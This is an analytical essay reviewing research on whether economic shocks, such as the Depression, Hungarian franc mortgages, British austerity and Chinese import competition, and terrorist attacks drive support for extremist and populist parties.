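Germany is the hardest case for Bermeo's argument, and she treats it as an exception. In *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013) report that anti-system parties of the right and left won about 13% of the German vote in 1928 and almost 60% in November 1932. Part of the rise occurs because they classify the DNVP as anti-system only from 1929. But if they count the DNVP and the smaller, center-right DVP as anti-system throughout, the share still rises from 36.1% to 60.2%.

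Many Germans abandoned the parties that supported democracy. Some of the Nazi gains fit Bermeo's point about new voters, but the DNVP and the liberals lost too much support for new voters to explain all of the gains.

On the other hand, the voters who opposed the republic had no common alternative. About 17% of voters chose the Communists in November 1932, and they didn't want Hitler as chancellor. Hindenburg could have again refused to appoint Hitler, whose party was losing support. Bermeo's argument therefore explains Hitler's appointment well, but it explains the earlier growth of his party poorly. Conservatives would have had little reason to bargain with Hitler if his party had still had under 3% of the vote.

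### Why fascists gained more in some countries

Germany was an extreme case. De Bromhead and colleagues studied 171 elections in 28 countries between 1919 and 1939, most of them in Europe. Anti-system parties' average share of the vote rose from under 4% before the Depression to almost 11% afterward. The comparison exaggerates the lasting change because the second figure uses the election after 1929 in which these parties did best in each country.

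The researchers focused mainly on the anti-system right, which they call fascist for short, although it includes some other extreme nationalists. They found that a single bad year had no reliable effect on the fascist vote, but poor growth over three years or more did. People may put up with a sudden shock and look for extreme solutions only when they stop expecting things to improve.

The average effect of falling growth on the fascist vote was fairly small. Where a fascist party already had some votes, a fall of about 13 percentage points in three-year growth raised its share by roughly 1.75 points. Germany's economy grew by about 18% in the three years to 1928 and shrank by about 16% in the three years to 1932. Based on the average effect, that reversal would have added 4.7 points to the fascist share of the vote. The actual increase was 19 points if the DNVP and DVP count as fascist throughout,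 and about 40 if the DNVP counts only from 1929.

Democracies that dated from before 1914 were much more resistant to fascism. Their fascist vote rose by less than 1.5 points after 1929, and slow growth had little effect on it. In newer democracies, growth had a larger effect than average, and a reversal like Germany's would have added 7.8 points to the fascist vote. That is less than half of the 19-point rise in Germany, so even a long slump in a new democracy doesn't fully explain the Nazis' gains.

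Defeat in the First World War also mattered. In the defeated countries other than Germany, the fascist vote rose by more than 8 percentage points after 1929, compared with 2.5 points in countries that had won or stayed neutral.

In countries where a party needed a larger share of the vote to enter parliament, fascists and communists won fewer seats for the same number of votes. The evidence that these thresholds also discouraged people from voting for extremists is weaker, because the effect on votes disappears when de Bromhead and colleagues adjust for the period of the election. A threshold would have done little to keep out the Nazis when they had 37% of the vote, and the historian Richard Evans points out that other electoral systems might have given them even more seats.

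In countries where fascists already had seats in parliament before the Depression, their vote rose by an average of 7.5 percentage points after 1929, compared with 1.3 points where they had none. Having deputies probably helped them organize and win attention, but they may also have had deputies because those countries were already receptive to them.

Communists benefited much less from the Depression. They gained in a few countries, including France, Greece and Chile, but de Bromhead and colleagues found no general link between slow growth and the communist vote. One likely reason is that in 1928 the Communist International, which directed the movement from Moscow, ordered its member parties to treat social democrats as their main enemy. This made a broad coalition on the left nearly impossible.

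De Bromhead and colleagues still find a link between growth and extremists' electoral success when they use growth figures from a year earlier. This matters because extremists' success can itself worsen a slump. But their regressions cover only about 25 countries, and the countries with young democracies, recent defeats in war and existing fascist parties were often the same ones, so the effects of these factors are hard to separate.

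### Sweden and the United States

The American slump was about as severe as the German one. In November 1932, two days after the Nazis lost ground in the German election, Americans elected Franklin Roosevelt president with 57% of the vote. The Socialist and Communist candidates together won less than 3%. Roosevelt's New Deal insured bank deposits, gave millions of people jobs on public works, and introduced old-age pensions and unemployment insurance.

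In Sweden, more than a fifth of trade-union members were out of work in 1932 and 1933. The Social Democrats came to power in 1932 and made a deal with the farmers' party the following year. The farmers' party supported public works for the unemployed in return for higher prices for farm produce. Swedish Nazi parties never won a seat in parliament. De Bromhead and colleagues name Sweden as one of the few places where the left gained much from the Depression. They attribute this to the Social Democrats' willingness to intervene in the economy, when social democrats in many other countries were still waiting for capitalism to collapse.

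Angry voters in both countries could choose a democratic opposition that promised to act. In Germany, however, the Social Democrats were keeping Brüning in office, and at first only the Nazis, and to some extent the Communists, campaigned against austerity. This may be a large part of why German voters turned to extremists to punish their government, while American voters replaced Herbert Hoover with a Democrat.

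But Germany also differed from both countries in other ways. The United States had a much older democracy, had been on the winning side in the war, and had an electoral system that made it very hard for new parties to break through. King and colleagues mention that other scholars have also pointed to Americans' faith in individual effort and a better future, and to flaws in the Weimar constitution. Sweden's democracy was young, since its kings had accepted parliament's right to choose the government only in 1917. But Sweden had stayed neutral in the war, and its output fell much less than Germany's. It also left the gold standard in September 1931, which probably did more for its recovery than the public works, most of which came later. The New Deal and the Swedish deal may have protected democracy, but these governments may also have been able to carry out reforms because their democracies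 were in less danger to begin with.

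## Europe and the United States after the 2008 crash

Populist parties in Europe gained 10 to 15 percentage points of the vote during the 2010s, according to an overview by the economist Sergei Guriev in EconPol Forum (2024). The 2008 crash was one possible cause, but governments also cut spending in the years after it, factory towns had been losing work to Chinese competitors since the 1990s, and more than a million refugees and migrants reached Europe in 2015. To separate the effects of these overlapping shocks, researchers have looked for places or people that one of them hit unusually hard.

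### Swiss franc mortgages in Hungary

In the mid-2000s, many Hungarian households took out mortgages in Swiss francs because the interest was lower than on new loans in forints. By 2008, more than 60% of household debt was in francs. The forint then fell by 23% against the franc before the election of April 2010, so borrowers who earned forints owed much more. The far right's share of the vote rose from 2.2% in 2006 to 16.7% in 2010. Nearly all of the 2010 share went to Jobbik, a party known for racist rhetoric about the Roma minority. The authorities had banned the party's paramilitary wing in 2009.

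Gyöngyösi and Verner (2020), in *Financial Crisis, Creditor-Debtor Conflict, and Populism*, used data from 3,475 Hungarian zip codes to compare areas that had similar debts relative to income but in different currencies. They could do this because the currency of a household's loan depended mainly on when it borrowed. The government subsidized forint mortgages from 2000 but reduced the subsidy in 2004, and foreign banks then began selling Swiss franc loans. Gyöngyösi and Verner also adjusted for education, since areas with more franc debt had fewer graduates, and areas with fewer graduates swung more to the far right.

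Before the crash, the far right was about equally weak everywhere. Between 2006 and 2010, its vote rose from 2.0% to 19.4% in the quarter of areas with the most foreign-currency loans, and from 2.4% to 13.7% in the quarter with the fewest. After the adjustments, Gyöngyösi and Verner estimate that the far right gained 4.4 points more in an area where all loans were in foreign currency than in one where none were. In the average area 63% of loans were in foreign currency, so the debt shock added about

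0.63 × 4.4 ≈ 2.8 points

to the far right's national share, or a fifth of its rise. The effect was still there in the elections of 2014 and 2018.

Even the least exposed areas swung to the far right by more than 11 points, so most of the rise must have come from other causes or from anger at the crisis among people without franc loans.

The borrowers themselves seem to have voted for the party that offered them help. Jobbik promised to suspend evictions for a year and convert the loans into cheap forint ones. Fidesz, the main opposition party, did not mention foreign-currency borrowers in its manifesto, and the governing Socialists mentioned them only vaguely. In a survey two months before the election, people with a foreign-currency loan were about 6 percentage points more likely to support the far right than people without a loan, while having a forint loan made no clear difference. Many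 forint borrowers also fell behind on their payments, but the far right did not gain noticeably more in the places where they did. In Poland, the political scientist John Ahlquist and colleagues also found that distressed foreign-currency borrowers were more likely to support a right-wing populist party that promised them generous relief.

Gyöngyösi and Verner found no sign that the debt shock worked by making people xenophobic. In Hungary's 2016 referendum on EU refugee quotas, areas with more foreign-currency debt were slightly less hostile to the quotas. This test is imperfect because the vote took place six years later and the opposition parties urged a boycott.

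### Benefit cuts and Brexit

From 2010, Britain's Conservative-led government cut spending on welfare and social protection by about 16% per person. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer 2019) argues that these cuts drove voters to the right-wing populist UK Independence Party (UKIP), then the only sizable party that wanted to leave the European Union, and that the cuts probably decided the 2016 referendum in favor of leaving.

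The cuts fell most heavily on poor areas. Fetzer's research summary, *Austerity caused Brexit* (2019), gives annual losses ranging from £177 per working-age adult in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool, a struggling seaside resort. Using difference-in-differences, he estimates that the cuts added an average of 3.5 percentage points to UKIP's vote in European elections, 3.8 points in parliamentary elections and 6.5 points in local ones. By 2015 the effect in local elections had reached 11.9 points. Before the cuts began, UKIP had not been gaining faster in local elections in the harder-hit districts.

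But those districts also had more people with few qualifications and routine jobs, who might have turned to UKIP at that moment for other reasons. Fetzer therefore used an annual survey of the same people in about 40,000 households. He looked at three reforms that hit clearly defined groups. The "bedroom tax" cut housing benefit by 14% for social housing tenants with one spare room and by 25% for those with more. Another reform ended a local tax rebate for people on low incomes, and the third made disabled people go through new assessments.

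Support for UKIP rose by 2.6 to 5.1 percentage points among the people affected, depending on the reform. This is a large change, since only 4.7% of the whole sample supported the party. The results were similar when Fetzer compared each person only with their own earlier answers. People who had lost money also fell behind with their rent or local tax at about the time the cuts took effect. Those affected by the reforms became more likely to say that public officials don't care.

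Fetzer's claim about the referendum also depends on how UKIP support translated into Leave votes. Leave won by 3.8 points, so Remain would have won if about two voters in a hundred had switched. For each extra point UKIP had gained in a district's local elections, the Leave vote there was about 0.9 points higher. If austerity added 6.5 points to UKIP's local vote, it may have added about 6 points (6.5 × 0.9) to the Leave vote. However, the 0.9 figure is only a correlation between districts, and other causes of UKIP support could also have raised the Leave vote.

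The survey suggests a much smaller direct effect. The three reforms affected about 10% of respondents, who were roughly 7 percentage points more likely to support Leave than otherwise similar people. That amounts to about 0.7 percentage points of the national vote, too little to change the result. For Fetzer to be right, austerity must also have influenced many people whom these three reforms did not affect. This is possible, because cuts to tax credits affected far more households and the lost income hurt local businesses. Fetzer estimates that local output fell by about £2.40 for every pound of lost benefits. But whether Remain would have won without austerity is still uncertain.

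Some critics rejected the argument altogether. In *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (2019), Fetzer recalls that one of the first, the founder of a research firm, told him there had been no austerity at all. That depends on the type of spending, since pension spending rose steadily while education spending fell by 19% after inflation. An article in The Independent, *Brexit wasn't caused by austerity, and here's the proof*, objects that people disagree about whom to blame for hardship, and that political discontent may come before the economic grievance. Fetzer's survey results answer the second objection fairly well, because people moved toward UKIP after losing a benefit, and the government chose when they lost it.

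UKIP had most of its influence without holding office. It won only one seat in the 2015 general election, but the Conservatives had promised a referendum on EU membership partly because they feared losing votes to it.

Austerity has been linked to extremist voting elsewhere in Europe too. The economists Ricardo Duque Gabriel, Mathias Klein and Ana Sofia Pessoa studied more than 200 elections in the regions of several European countries. Governments often cut spending because the economy is already doing badly, so the researchers used only national austerity programs that had other motives. They compared regions that depended more on national spending with those that depended less. A 1% fall in a region's public spending raised the combined vote share of extremist parties on the left and right by around 3 percentage points and lowered turnout. The estimate can't hold for large cuts, because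 a 10% cut would add 30 points, but it supports Fetzer's basic finding.

### Competition from China

China's exports to rich countries grew enormously from the 1990s, and factories that made similar goods shrank or closed. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig (2018) studied how this affected elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. Their data end before the crash, so anything they found began before it.

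They measured each region's exposure by the industries it had specialized in. The calculation is roughly

exposure = sum over industries of (share of the region's workers in the industry) × (growth in Chinese imports per worker in that industry).

Suppose a country's imports of Chinese textiles grew by €5,000 per textile worker. A region with 20% of its workers in textiles would score €1,000, and one with 2% would score €100.

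A country may import more from China because its own demand is booming or its own factories are failing. To remove these effects, Colantone and Stanig used Chinese exports to the United States to predict Chinese exports to Europe. If American and European imports of Chinese shoes rise together, the likely cause is that China has become better at making shoes. Colantone and Stanig found that regions more exposed to Chinese imports shifted toward nationalist and radical-right parties.

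In the United States, competition from Chinese imports changed which candidates won within the two main parties. David Autor and colleagues found that majority-white areas exposed to these imports became more likely to elect conservative Republicans to Congress, while exposed areas with nonwhite majorities became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Television viewers in exposed areas also shifted toward more right-leaning news. The researchers call their evidence strong but not definitive.

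Anger about lost jobs has benefited different parties at different times and places. American voters hurt by trade tended to help the Democrats in presidential elections before 2012, and the Republicans afterward. In Italy, many such voters left the radical right once the Five Star Movement offered an alternative. Guiso and colleagues found that exposure to imports lowered the populist vote in European countries outside the eurozone, most of them in Eastern Europe.

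In *The Surge of Economic Nationalism in Western Europe* (2019), Colantone and Stanig mainly blame governments' failure to deal with the unequal effects of economic shocks. The British evidence fits this explanation well. The earnings of Britons without qualifications had been falling behind for years, and from 2005 rising benefits offset part of the gap. Benefits stopped growing in 2011, shortly before UKIP's rise in the districts that depended on them most.

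### What "a third" means

The blog post *Does economic hardship really explain populism?* examines a meta-analysis of 36 studies of whether economic insecurity causes populism. Several of these studies conclude that insecurity explains about a third of a recent populist surge.

The figure of a third is a recurring result. The meta-analysis does not report an average because it treats the studies as too different to average. The figure refers to the rise in the populist vote, not the whole vote. If populists climb from 10% to 22%, a third of the rise is 4 points, which is less than a fifth of their voters. Estimates for single shocks can be lower. Foreign-currency debt explains a fifth of the far right's rise in Hungary, and Commerzbank's lending cut explains around 8% of the populist rise in Germany.

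The blog post assigns the other two-thirds to causes such as cultural anxiety, identity politics and the media. But shares of this kind don't have to add up to 100%. If people in a town voted for populists only when they had both lost income and disliked immigration, removing either condition would remove all of those votes, so each would explain 100% of them.

Publication bias is a more serious problem. All 36 studies reported at least one significant effect in the expected direction, which is suspicious. Of their 144 estimates, 96 were significant and positive, 41 were not significant, and 7 were significant in the opposite direction. The less precise estimates also tended to be larger, as one would expect if researchers and journals publish small studies mainly when they find an effect.

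The researchers corrected for this using partial correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two things are linked after adjusting for others. The correction reduced the average from 0.058 to 0.016, a drop of more than 70%, though it remained significantly above zero. Partial correlations are calculated from each estimate's statistical significance and sample size, so they can't be converted into votes, and the drop doesn't mean that a third should really be a tenth. The true effect is probably smaller than published studies suggest, but nobody knows by how much.

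According to the blog post, the evidence is also stronger for some kinds of hardship than for others. Only 28 of 47 estimates for import competition and 24 of 42 for labor market insecurity were significant and positive. The evidence was stronger for austerity and for people's own sense of hardship. The author suspects that this sense of hardship often reflects gloomy news or party loyalty instead of real losses. That is a fair concern about surveys of how people feel, but it doesn't apply to Hungary, where Gyöngyösi and Verner took the debts from credit records, or to tenants whose housing benefit fell by 14%.

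### Economics against culture

The main rival explanation is cultural. The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argue that as Western societies became more liberal about gender, sexuality and ethnic diversity, older and less educated people came to feel like strangers in their own countries and turned to authoritarian populists. But Armin Schäfer, another political scientist, re-examined the evidence and found that it did not support the claim of a backlash by older generations.

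Timing is another problem for cultural explanations. Rodrik (2020), in *Why Does Globalization Fuel Populism?*, notes that culture changes too slowly to explain a sudden rise in the populist vote. A shock to jobs or incomes is a more likely cause.

The political scientist Yotam Margalit accepts that economic shocks can move some votes, but argues that explaining a marginal change in support is different from explaining its overall level. In the Brexit referendum, if austerity accounted for 6 points of Leave's 52%, it decided the result, yet almost nine-tenths of Leave's support would have existed without it. Austerity could therefore explain why Leave won without explaining why most of its 17 million voters supported it.

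Rodrik found the same difference among Donald Trump's voters in 2016. In a survey of about 4,300 Americans, people who worried about their finances were no more likely than others to vote for Trump, after adjusting for race, education and other factors, while hostility to racial equality strongly predicted a vote for him. But the 154 people who had voted for Barack Obama in 2012 and then for Trump were unusually worried about money, and also more hostile to racial equality than other Obama voters. The link between financial worries and switching disappeared once Rodrik adjusted for views on trade, immigration and bank regulation, which could mean that the worries didn't matter or that they influenced votes by shaping those views.

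An economic shock can produce votes that look culturally motivated in at least two ways. Insecure people may draw a sharper line between "us" and outsiders. Politicians may also steer the argument toward identity, for example because a right-wing party expects to lose a debate about inequality. Rodrik found almost no systematic work on the second possibility when he reviewed the research in 2020.

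The political scientist Simone Cremaschi and colleagues studied an Italian reform that reduced access to public services in municipalities with fewer than 5,000 residents. The far right gained more in these places than in slightly larger ones. Residents became more concerned about immigration, although the reform had nothing to do with it, and far-right politicians began to link immigration to public services more often. In 2016, British campaigners similarly blamed immigrants for the strain on hospitals after several years in which health spending had barely grown.

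Colantone and Stanig found that people in regions exposed to Chinese imports became less supportive of liberal political values, but their views on matters such as raising children did not change. One would expect both to shift if the imports had made people more authoritarian in general. Leonardo Baccini and Stephen Weymouth found that white voters in areas losing factory jobs turned to Trump in 2016, whereas nonwhite voters in those areas turned to the Democrats. The same loss evidently means different things to different groups, which neither a purely economic nor a purely cultural theory predicts.

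Economic losses can increase support for populists without first making people hostile to outsiders, as the Hungarian borrowers show. In Sweden, too, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues found that people who had lost out economically became more distrustful, and that growing opposition to immigration was secondary. Several studies have also found that redistribution reduces support for populists, which suggests that culture doesn't fully explain that support.

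### Did voters change, or did leaders?

The American political scientist Larry Bartels questions whether European voters changed, as both camps tend to assume. In surveys from the early 2000s to 2019, average attitudes toward immigration, European integration and democracy barely moved, despite the crash and the refugee crisis. Bartels argues that populist parties tapped long-standing discontent, and that democracy eroded where political leaders chose to dismantle it. In *The Backlash Against Globalization*, Walter (2021) likewise finds no large swing in public opinion against globalization, and attributes the backlash to politicians who politicized the issue.

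Average opinion can stay the same even when groups change, for instance if graduates become more liberal while factory workers become less so. And even if opinions did not change, the populist share of the vote rose by 10 to 15 points in a decade. An economic shock could make people act on views they already held. For example, a British tenant who had always disliked the EU might have kept voting Labour until the bedroom tax. Bartels's evidence therefore counts strongly against the idea that crises turned Europeans into extremists, but only weakly against the claim that crises helped extremist parties win votes.

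Hungary best supports his emphasis on leaders. Jobbik has never governed. Fidesz, which most scholars then considered an ordinary conservative party, won the 2010 election. Its leader, Viktor Orbán, used a two-thirds majority in parliament to write a new constitution and weaken the checks on his power. Voters had not asked for this, and many had only wanted to remove an unpopular government.

Gyöngyösi and Verner find that in Hungary, exposure to foreign-currency loans raised the vote of the center-right parties, led by Fidesz, by about as much as it raised the far right's, while the governing center-left lost heavily. They also argue that competition from the far-right party Jobbik pulled Fidesz to the right. On September 1, 2011, Jobbik started collecting signatures for a petition to make banks convert foreign-currency loans at the original exchange rate. Less than three weeks later, parliament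 passed a Fidesz plan that let borrowers repay early at a favorable rate. Fidesz later adopted other Jobbik proposals, including harsher criminal sentences and a fence on the southern border.

This is good evidence that Jobbik influenced particular policies, but much weaker evidence that it caused the erosion of Hungarian democracy, because Fidesz, with two-thirds of the seats, had its own reasons to remove the limits on its power.

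## Elections after terrorist attacks

Terrorist attacks are in one way easier to study than economic crises, because each has an exact date and place. Researchers can compare towns that suffered an attack with towns that did not, or people surveyed just before an attack with others surveyed just after it.

A terrorist attack can raise support for the government, for hawkish policies such as tougher security laws or military force, or for extremist parties. These effects don't always occur together. Voters who want a harder line may turn against a government they consider weak, and they can often vote for a hawkish mainstream party instead of an extremist one.

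### Attacks and rockets in Israel

Berrebi and Klor (2008), in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?*, studied Israel's five parliamentary elections between 1988 and 2003. They counted Likud and the religious, nationalist and Russian immigrant parties as the right bloc, and excluded centrist parties. When a locality suffered an attack in the three months before an election, the right bloc's share of the combined left and right vote there rose by 1.35 percentage points.

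An earlier draft, Berrebi and Klor (2007), shows how they arrived at this figure. Each death added 0.45 points, and the average attack killed almost three people. Localities that suffered attacks already leaned further right than the rest, by more than 26 points in 1999, so the researchers compared each locality with itself over time. The effect was only slightly smaller when they left out the settlements in the territories Israel occupied in 1967.

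Part of the local swing reflects a national one. When Berrebi and Klor adjusted for the number of people killed nationwide, the local effect of each death fell to 0.23 percentage points, or about 0.7 points per attack. In a town with 2% of the country's voters, a swing of that size would add only about 0.01 points to the right bloc's national vote share.

An attack's national effect therefore depends on how people elsewhere react, and the draft and the published article differ on this. In the draft, Berrebi and Klor found that each death also moved other localities slightly to the right, and concluded that terrorism does not polarize voters. In the published version, they found that left-leaning localities moved right after deaths in their own area but left after deaths elsewhere, and concluded that terrorism does polarize voters. The local effect is much better established than the national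 one, because with only five elections to compare, it is difficult to separate the effect of the national death toll from everything else that changed between them.

The draft also found that the right bloc gained from attacks whether the left or the right was in office, which suggests that voters wanted the right's policies. If voters had rallied behind the government, attacks would have helped the left when it governed, and if they had punished the government, attacks would have hurt the right when it governed.

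Rocket fire from Gaza provides a second test. Militants have fired rockets at southern Israel since 2001, and the rockets' range has changed over time, so the threat reached some towns years before others. Getmansky and Zeitzoff (2014), in *Terrorism and Voting*, treated this as a natural experiment, since a town's vote doesn't affect how far a rocket can fly. They compared localities inside and outside the range and found that the right-wing vote share was 2 to 6 percentage points higher inside it.

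It is less clear that the threat alone is enough. Other evidence on the rockets indicates that the right bloc gained about 4 points because of actual fire, not because of being within range. But warning sirens in 2014 seem to have helped Likud even though Israel's missile defenses intercepted almost all the rockets. Sirens in the last days before the vote added 2.9 points to Likud's share, while earlier ones had no effect.

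A vote for a hawkish party does not necessarily produce a more hawkish policy. Peri, Rees and Smith (2021) report in *Terrorism and Political Attitudes* that the economists Eric Gould and Esteban Klor found attacks made Israelis more willing to give up territory in a peace agreement, but also more likely to support the right. Gould and Klor explain this by a change in the parties' positions. Likud had once asserted sovereignty over the occupied territories, but later declared itself willing to give up some territory for peace. Israelis who voted for Likud after an attack may have cared more about having a tough negotiator than about keeping the land.

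These findings concern a bloc led by one of the country's main parties, so they show that terrorism helped hardliners but don't establish whether it helped extremists. They also predate the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war it started.

### The Madrid bombings

On March 11, 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people, three days before a general election. The conservative government, which had supported the Iraq War, quickly blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. Evidence soon pointed to Islamists instead, and many Spaniards accused the government of misleading them. The Socialists, who had promised to bring Spanish troops home from Iraq, won the election.

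Spaniards living abroad had voted before the March 11 bombings, and the economist José Montalvo used this to test whether the attacks changed the result. His difference-in-differences calculation compares the change in their vote since earlier elections with the change among people who voted after the bombings. This isolates the effect of the bombings only if the two groups' votes would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is a strong assumption, because emigrants may have followed the campaign less closely.

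Montalvo and the political scientist Valentina Bali both concluded that the bombings contributed significantly to the government's defeat. Peri and colleagues also cite a study by Ignacio Lago and José Ramón Montero, which concluded that the attacks had not changed Spaniards' electoral preferences. These conclusions are compatible if the bombings mainly brought out people who already preferred the Socialists but might otherwise have stayed at home. Turnout was about seven percentage points higher than in 2000.

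Even if Montalvo is right, his method can't separate the effect of the bombings from the effect of the government's response to them. If ETA had been responsible, the government's hard line against the group might have won the conservatives votes. Instead, they seem to have lost votes because voters could connect the attack with an unpopular war and because the government's explanation was discredited within days. The party that gained was the more dovish of the two main parties, and it was not extremist.

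### Small attacks in Germany

The best evidence that terrorism can help a far-right party comes from Germany, and most of the attackers there were themselves right-wing extremists.

In *Terrorism and Voting*, Sabet, Liebald and Friebel (2023) examined 232 attacks between 2010 and 2020, most of them small. On average, there was one injury per attack and about one death for every five attacks. In about three-quarters of the municipalities attacked, right-wing extremists carried out the first attack, and about three-quarters of these first attacks targeted foreigners.

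Places that attract attacks differ from places that don't, so Sabet and colleagues compared German municipalities where an attack succeeded with those where one failed, for example because a bomb did not go off. Before the attacks, the two groups had similar incomes, numbers of refugees and support for the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). In state elections, the AfD's vote share was about 6 percentage points higher after a successful attack than after a failed one, a relative increase of 37%. Successful attacks had no clear overall effect in federal elections, but the AfD gained about 4 percentage points after those that received the most news coverage.

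Just 11 of the 124 municipalities had experienced only failed attacks, so the whole comparison depends on those 11. The result held when Sabet and colleagues left out each municipality in turn, and when they randomly reshuffled which attacks counted as successful to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap.

They also estimate that successful attacks raised turnout in state elections by about 16 points, which is hard to believe given that most of the attacks killed nobody. Some other difference between the 11 municipalities and the rest may be inflating both this estimate and the 6-point estimate of the AfD's gain, though the AfD probably did benefit.

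Sabet and colleagues suggest that the effect appears mainly in state elections because German states control most policing and decide where to house asylum seekers. If so, people voting in a state and a federal election on the same day should be more likely to choose the AfD in the state election. The difference was tiny and could easily be due to chance.

Violence against foreigners may help the AfD, which campaigns against immigration, because it makes voters worry more about immigration. In a survey that interviews the same people every year, residents moved toward the AfD after a successful attack and worried more about immigration, but not more about terrorism. Local newspapers may have contributed. Their stories about successful attacks used more words related to Islam and terror, and fewer related to right-wing populism, than their stories about failed ones, although the attackers'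 motives were similar. Readers may have come to see migrants as a source of trouble, even when migrants were the victims.

### How much attitudes change

Votes depend on which parties are running and what they say, so many researchers measure attitudes instead. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt 2022) combined 1,733 estimates from 326 studies with more than 400,000 respondents. The average correlation with terrorism was 0.13 for hostility to outgroups such as Muslims and immigrants, 0.13 for conservative attitudes, and 0.09 for support for the nation and its leaders.

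These effects are small. Godefroidt illustrates them with a scale on which people rate their feelings from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A rating of 50 would fall to about 43 for illegal immigrants and rise to about 57 for the Republican Party.

Even this may overstate the effect of attacks. Almost half of the studies surveyed people only once, and many estimates relate people's politics to how threatened, afraid or angry terrorism makes them. People who already dislike Muslims may worry more about Islamist attacks, which would produce a correlation even if attacks changed no one's mind. When researchers instead used exposure to a particular attack, or to news about it, the correlation with outgroup hostility fell to 0.04 and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. That correlation corresponds to a shift of 2 to 3 points on the same 100-point scale.

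The average also combines results that differ by country and type of terrorism. The correlation with outgroup hostility was about 0.16 in American and Israeli studies and 0.08 elsewhere. It was 0.12 for Islamist terrorism and 0.06 for other kinds, though the 0.06 could be due to chance. Islamist attacks also had a larger effect on conservative attitudes, but that effect did not differ significantly by country.

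In Europe, several well-known attacks seem to have done little to turn people against immigrants. Peri and colleagues used the European Social Survey to compare answers from the two weeks before and after fatal attacks in nine countries, and found little change in attitudes to immigration. Another researcher found the same in France after the shootings at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015. By contrast, support for restricting immigration rose across Europe after an Islamist murdered the Dutch filmmaker Theo van Gogh in 2004.

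### Do people get used to terrorism?

Some commentators and political scientists believe that Western publics have become so desensitized to Islamist terrorism that new attacks no longer change their attitudes. The raw numbers seem to support this. In an extended version of Godefroidt's data, with 837 estimates for Islamist terrorism in Western democracies between 2001 and 2019, the effects shrank by about 0.01 standard deviations a year.

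But 63% of the studies from before 2005 took place in the United States, compared with 22% of the later ones, and many of those early US studies were about September 11. The decline almost disappears after adjusting for this difference, the number of deaths and the studies' methods. There is also little sign that effects are smaller in countries that have already had many attacks.

Attacks near London Bridge killed eight people in June 2017 and two in November 2019. Both occurred during election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using a website that matched their views with the parties' positions. Users' support for strict security policies rose by 0.15 to 0.20 standard deviations after the 2017 attack and by 0.12 to 0.13 after the 2019 one. Their opposition to immigration rose by about half as much each time. Most differences between the two years were small enough to be due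 to chance, and the changes were still visible on election day. People who use such websites are younger and better educated than the average voter, but the results held when researchers weighted the samples to match the population.

These similar changes in attitudes came before very different election results. Five days after the 2017 attack, the governing Conservatives lost their majority, after a campaign in which Labour criticized them for cutting police numbers. UKIP got less than 2% of the vote. In 2019 the Conservatives won a large majority. Brexit and much else influenced both elections, so the results are weak evidence of how the attacks affected the vote. But they show that a public can become more hawkish without rewarding either the government or the populist right.

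How long the effects last seems to depend on the attack. In monthly British surveys, the share of people who thought the risk of terrorism was getting worse rose from about 52% to more than 75% in the first days after deadly attacks. After the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, worry and anger stayed high for at least four months. After two smaller attacks, at Glasgow airport in 2007 and on the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013, these feelings mostly faded within about a month, around the time that news coverage did.

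Foiled airline plots also raised people's sense of risk, though by less and for a shorter time. The German study used failed attacks as its baseline, so if those attacks also helped the AfD a little, the study would understate the full effect of successful ones.

Fear usually has to last until election day to affect the result, and in Israel attacks changed more votes the closer they were to the election. Little is known about effects that last for years, because only 22 of the 326 studies in Godefroidt's review followed people over time.

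### Rallying behind the government

The best-known rally effect followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders*, by Nägel, Nivette and Czymara, reports that President George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% the day before the attacks to 90% less than two weeks later, the highest ever recorded for an American president. The usual explanation is that people who feel threatened as a group draw closer together and put more trust in their leaders, whatever they thought of them before.

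September 11 is a poor guide to other attacks. In Godefroidt's data, the correlation between terrorism and support for the nation and its leaders was 0.22 in studies about September 11 and 0.06 in the rest. It was practically zero in Israel.

Nägel and colleagues tested whether Europeans rally after terrorist attacks by looking for every jihadist attack that killed a civilian while the European Social Survey was interviewing people in that country. Their article, *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust?* (2024), covers eight cases in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Israel and Russia. For each case, they compared people who happened to answer before the attack with people who answered after it, using 0-to-10 ratings of trust in the police, the legal system, parliament and politicians.

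Trust rose clearly after the *Charlie Hebdo* shootings, when huge crowds marched in French cities. After van Gogh's murder, trust rose in parliament but not in other institutions. Trust also rose somewhat after an attack in Israel in 2012. It hardly changed after the truck attack on a Berlin Christmas market in 2016 or a suicide bombing in Tel Aviv in 2003 that killed more than 20 people. After the bombing of a Moscow airport in 2011, trust in the police and the courts fell. People may blame the institutions that should have prevented an attack, which would counteract any rise in trust.

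None of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero when averaged over the eight cases. The closest to statistical significance was a 0.14-point increase in trust in parliament. Eight cases are too few to rule out a small average effect, but they do show that a government can't count on a large one.

The rally after an attack may also be limited to the region attacked. Peri and colleagues found little change in trust across whole countries, but people in the attacked region became more trusting of parliament and more satisfied with the government. Their data come from the same survey and include some of the same attacks, so the two studies are not fully independent. People who trust parliament more after an attack may also still vote for the opposition.

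Surges in a leader's popularity after an attack could matter even if they rarely decide elections, because a leader with 90% approval meets little resistance when asking for emergency powers or going to war.

### Does threat make people authoritarian?

Another theory is that fear makes people more authoritarian, meaning more inclined to obey strong leaders, punish rule-breakers and distrust outsiders. Some psychologists expect this effect in nearly everyone, including liberals. Others think threats mainly affect people who already have authoritarian leanings.

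Godefroidt's results broadly fit the theory. The conservative attitudes most closely linked to terrorism were right-wing authoritarianism (a correlation of 0.17) and support for strict security at the expense of civil liberties (0.16). But people with authoritarian leanings may be quicker to feel threatened. For conservative attitudes in general, the correlation was between 0.16 and 0.18 when researchers asked people how threatened or emotional they felt, but only 0.07 when they used exposure to a particular attack. Attacks probably push people in an authoritarian direction, but less than the highest figures suggest.

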